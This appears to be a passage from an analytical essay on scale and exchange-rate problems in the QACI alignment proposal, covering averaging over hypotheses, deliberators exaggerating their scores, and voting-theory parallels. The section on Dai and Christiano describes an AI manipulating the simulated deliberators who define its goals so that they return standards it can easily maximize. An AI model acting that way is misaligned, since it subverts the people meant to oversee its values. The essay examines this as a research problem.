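An AI may also be unsure which process the definition picks out. In QACI, different people may be sitting at the computer in the various universes that fit the data. In an exchange with Leake, one reader restated the construction in a few lines. Let α be a hypothesis about the world, μ the AI's probability distribution over such hypotheses, and u_α the function that the answer would define if α were true. A policy π, which is a complete plan of action, then has the score

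u(π) = ∫ u_α(π) dμ(α).

This is the probability-weighted average of all the functions. It has the same form as MEC, with possible answers in place of moral theories, and the integral does not correct for differences in scale.

Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* does include one kind of normalization. For each possible location of the question file, it rescales the weights of the possible scoring functions so that they sum to 1. Otherwise a location would count for less merely because its answer was hard to find. The rescaling changes how much weight each function gets, but not how widely its scores are spread between 0 and 1.

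Suppose 90% of the weight is on the intended person, whose cautious function scores two plans 0.52 and 0.50. The other 10% is on a stray file that happens to define a function scoring them 0 and 1. The weighted averages are 0.468 and 0.55, so the second plan scores higher. Leake hopes that the "signal" from the right functions will outweigh the "noise" from accidental mismatches. That is plausible if the stray functions are numerous and disagree with one another, but a careful person who uses only the middle of the range weakens the signal.

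The reader worried that hostile agents might have produced some of the answers, and proposed that the AI draw one hypothesis at random, with the probabilities in μ, and maximize its function alone instead of averaging. If hostile agents account for 5% of the weight, they can shift the comparison between two policies by up to 0.05 when the AI averages. That is enough to reverse any choice in which the other functions favor one policy by less than about 0.053 on average. With a random draw, there is a 95% chance that they have no influence.

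A draw also removes the exchange rate, since multiplying a function's scores by ten makes no difference if the AI uses no other function. But *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes two problems with choosing a theory by lottery. If one theory scores three options 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them 100, 99 and 0, the lottery never selects the middle option, though it is nearly the best under both. And if an agent holds a new lottery for each decision, a theory with 0.1% credence that favors some disastrous act will eventually win one.

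The reader would have the AI draw only once, which avoids repeated lotteries for a single system. As the paper points out, though, many teams might deploy agents that each make their own draw, and each revision of the credences might require a new draw. A 5% chance of giving a hostile function complete control is also alarming. Leake had explained that QACI averages so that the AI can take every hypothesis about the person into account instead of acting only on its best guess. That is a good reason to average functions that already share a scale, but it doesn't provide a common scale for functions that lack one.

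### Exaggeration

So far the deliberators have chosen their scale carelessly, but they might also choose it to influence the AI. The table shows what happens to options A and B if the people under each hypothesis report 1 for the option they prefer and 0 for the other.

| | First hypothesis (40%): A, B | Second hypothesis (60%): A, B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
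| Neither group exaggerates | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Only the second group does | 0.9, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Only the first group does | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Both groups do | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The second group gets the option it favors by exaggerating, whatever the first group does. When both groups exaggerate, the expected values are just the credences, so it no longer matters how strongly either view favors its option.

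People in a hypothetical deliberation may have a motive to exaggerate, even though the AI never reads their report and acts only on its prediction of it. Exaggeration works only if the AI foresees it, so a deliberator who considers only what her answer will cause has no reason to exaggerate. But she may notice that the AI's prediction matches her reasoning, as one calculator's display matches another's, and conclude that people who reason as she does get better results by exaggerating. After a few thousand years of studying decision theory, the deliberators might well think this way.

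They wouldn't necessarily be lying, either. Multiplying 0.2 and 0.4 by 5 and subtracting 1 gives 0 and 1, so the exaggerated scores are a positive affine transformation of the original ones. If A and B were the only options, both pairs would represent the second view equally well, and calling only one pair honest would assume that there is a correct scale. With more options, the extreme scores can distort the view. If a third option is a catastrophe, a group that scores A at 0 must either score the catastrophe at 0 too, which misstates how the group ranks the two, or use numbers below 0.

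Voting theorists have studied a close parallel. In range voting, each voter gives every candidate a score within fixed limits, and the candidate with the highest total wins. *Preference intensity representation* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2014) shows that two rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extreme ballots. Range voting is then equivalent to approval voting, in which voters can only approve or disapprove of each candidate. This is because a single voter's score matters only when two candidates are almost tied. In a large electorate, raising a score by twice as much has about twice the effect, so if raising it slightly helps, raising it to the maximum helps more.

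*Overstating*, an earlier paper on the same question, adds that voters need not exaggerate when there are only a few of them. A QACI agent that averages over a vast number of hypotheses resembles a large electorate, while an agent with two hypotheses resembles a small one. With only two options, however, the number of voters doesn't matter, because a group can never make its preferred option lose by exaggerating how much it prefers that option.

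*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* reports the same pattern in experiments with artificial voters. The researchers trained a separate program to represent each moral theory and gave each program a budget of votes, weighted by the theory's credence. The programs voted on an agent's actions in a simple version of the trolley problem. In the basic case, the agent could divert a runaway trolley from a group of people toward one bystander. Both programs spent their whole budgets on their preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people were on the track.

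In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, do nothing, or divert the trolley toward two people. Diverting the trolley was a compromise because it was neither theory's worst option, but the agent never chose it, apart from minor artifacts. The programs behaved less tactically when they had less information. When a second dilemma with unknown stakes was still to come, they saved some votes if little was at stake in the first. When they trained without knowing which theory they would face, the agent sometimes chose the compromise.

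Leake lists some ideas for limiting the power of extreme scores in QACI. Each function could have a finite amount of "votestuff" to divide among the options, or the AI could treat extreme ratings as less probable. The trolley experiments suggest that a fixed budget would not be enough, particularly for an AI that acts only once and so has no later decision to save for. Discounting extreme ratings would also penalize deliberators whose extreme ratings reflect extreme stakes.

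Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining procedure, which they hope would make it harder for scoring functions to threaten one another. Some bargaining rules, such as John Nash's solution, have the further advantage that multiplying one party's scores by ten doesn't change the result. But the designer would have to choose a fallback outcome for Nash's solution in case the parties fail to agree.

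### Dai's exchanges with Christiano

The AI can also influence the deliberators. In the 2012 LessWrong discussion, the researcher Wei Dai considered Christiano's suggestion that the process return a single number for the AI to control. Dai worried that the AI could exploit its link with the hypothetical people to make them return a definition that was easy to maximize. On further thought, Dai considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever the people returned.

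Another participant replied that the AI has no such control as long as the people never listen to it or simulate it, and that they should treat it like any other dangerous program. Christiano agreed about the early stages but said that the people would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they control it. Dai took this to mean that they might partly simulate the AI to see what it would do under different definitions, once they understood how to do so safely.

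The dispute matters for the scale because the AI could make V easy to maximize by getting the deliberators to adopt generous standards, like those of the cheerful person in the earlier example. Keeping the AI out prevents this, but then the deliberators can't tailor their scores to what it would do.

In a later exchange about the chain of future people, Dai asked how anyone could get a useful opinion from a person at the end, whose mind would be on their own life and problems. Someone could copy the person into a virtual environment and explain the situation, but the copy would then know it wasn't living in the real world, which was one of the problems the new proposal was supposed to avoid.

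Christiano answered that, ideally, each person would be asked only what they wanted their own future to look like. The AI would turn to a different possible future only if it could give people what they wanted more effectively there. People would never have to grade their whole world against the alternatives.

But Christiano also saw how this could fail. People might become wiser and realize that something in their past had gone badly wrong. If they reported it, the AI would avoid that future and they would never exist, so they might claim to be satisfied. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this, and thought similar problems would be even worse for many other ways of defining values, because overseers might rate their own world far above the alternatives.

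If every population inflated its ratings by the same amount, the ranking of futures would stay the same. But some populations may be more candid than others. Suppose one would honestly rate its world 0.7, while another, in a worse world, would defensively rate its own 0.8. The AI would then steer toward the worse world. People in these populations have a much more personal motive to exaggerate than the supporters of options A and B, because their own existence depends on the number they give.

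### Possible remedies

The deliberators could agree on a scale before their views diverge. In later comments, Christiano suggested that people might rate the AI's behavior on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that nothing morally relevant happens. Fixing the zero point determines the constant added to a theory's scores, but not the factor that multiplies them.

Christiano also suggested a scale from 0% for a barren universe to 100% for one that people use as well as possible. This fixes two points and therefore the multiplier, but it also makes the gap between them equally large on every view, much as Lockhart's rule would. And someone who thinks only suffering matters might consider a barren universe ideal, in which case the two points would coincide.

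The group could make an early agreement more detailed by writing down, for example, that relieving human pain will still count for just as much if they later decide that animals matter equally. This would give "exaggeration" a clear meaning, because later reports could be compared with an agreed scale. Agreeing early also helps with motives, because people who don't yet know which view they will hold have a reason to want every view's supporters to report accurately. Once a view has 60% of the AI's credence, its supporters have nothing to gain from such an agreement, because they win every two-option choice if everyone exaggerates.

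The drawback is that the people who fix the scale know the least. They would set exchange rates between theories before hearing the arguments for them, and perhaps before anyone had thought of the theories. If later generations could amend the agreement, they would again have a motive to amend it in their own favor.

If deliberators are told that an uncertain AI will average their scores with other possible scores, they can at least choose their scale deliberately, but they can also exaggerate it. In QACI, the answer can refer to the hypothesis under which the AI is evaluating it, so the people may be able to work out what their counterparts under other hypotheses would return. They might then cooperate with those counterparts or try to exaggerate more than they do. Leake hopes that the people inside QACI will develop a good enough decision theory to deal with hostile counterparts, which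 leaves the process with another difficult problem to solve.

**Shielding the deliberators from the AI.** In QACI, the scoring program ignores all input, and the designer fixes the first question in advance, so the AI can't write a manipulative one. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) instead addresses the agent's motive. It establishes when certain value-learning agents have a reason to influence which values they end up with, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason. Compensation can make an agent indifferent. If an agent expects a score of 0.9 under lenient standards and 0.6 under strict ones, adding 0.3 to its score under the strict standards removes its reason to prefer the lenient ones.

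Neither method specifies which standards the deliberators should use or stops them from trying to influence the AI. Shielding is also harder if the deliberators are real people instead of hypothetical ones. In later comments, Christiano favors real deliberation, with an AI that protects people and provides for their needs while they think, so the AI can't be isolated from them.

The deliberators could score actions instead of possible worlds, and Christiano argues on Arbital that actions may be easier to evaluate. A possible world is enormous, and people might have to become very different to judge one, whereas "actions are close to home". If he is right, the deliberators might disagree less. But an AI that is unsure how they would score an action still has to average over the possible scores, and the table of options A and B applies unchanged.

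Waiting can do more to reduce the importance of the scale, if the delay isn't too harmful. Suppose option C keeps both A and B available while the AI learns more about the process, and that it scores 0.8 on the first view and 0.35 on the second. C then beats A and B with an expected value of 0.53. It also wins whenever the multiplier for the second view is between about 0.44 and 4, so the AI needs only a rough idea of the scale. But C can still lose if the second group exaggerates. If that group reports 1 for B and 0 for the others, C's expected value drops to 0.32 and B wins.

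### Better-informed judges

Defenders of these proposals can accept all this and reply that somebody has to compare moral theories, and that people with more time and knowledge should do it. Christiano argues along these lines on Arbital, and adds that an AI should be able to do whatever work he would do to settle such questions, at least as well as he would.

How much this helps depends on what exchange rates are. If there are hard-to-discover facts about them, better-informed people are more likely to discover those facts. The case is stronger on Riedener's constructivist account, where the right comparisons are the ones that ideally reasonable deliberation would produce. A process close to that ideal would come close to having authority over the rates by definition. But if Hudson and Gracely are right, and nothing could make a rate correct, a million years of study won't uncover one. The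 deliberators' choice might still deserve respect, as a fair arbitrator's decision does, but it would be no more accurate than the designer's.

The reply also assumes that the deliberators compare the theories. Those who remain uncertain have to, but those who are certain of one theory don't, and no group controls how the AI weighs its answer against the answers other groups might have given. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* suggests inferring a common scale from experts' judgments about what to do under moral uncertainty. A designer could similarly improve the definition by having it ask the deliberators what an agent should do if it were 40% confident in one view and 60% confident in the other. Even deliberators who were certain of one view would then have to consider how much is at stake according to each. Hedonists and their opponents might also agree more about this question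 than about hedonism.

Dai doubts that we can trust deliberation about values. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai argued that solving the problems with such deliberation seems to require at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy should proceed. The breakthrough would have to show the right way to reflect on values, and do so convincingly enough that everyone came to agree. Dai added that morality is in large part a status game, which people rarely admit because admitting it would lower their status. If so, claims about how much is at stake deserve particular suspicion, since insisting that a cause matters enormously is an easy way to look virtuous.

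Deliberators could fall well short of universal agreement and still compare theories better than a designer working to a deadline. Dai's concern is most serious if small differences at the start, such as someone's mood on first hearing an argument, lead groups to different conclusions thousands of years later. Each group might then be thoughtful, well informed and sure of its scale, but the AI would still have to average their answers.
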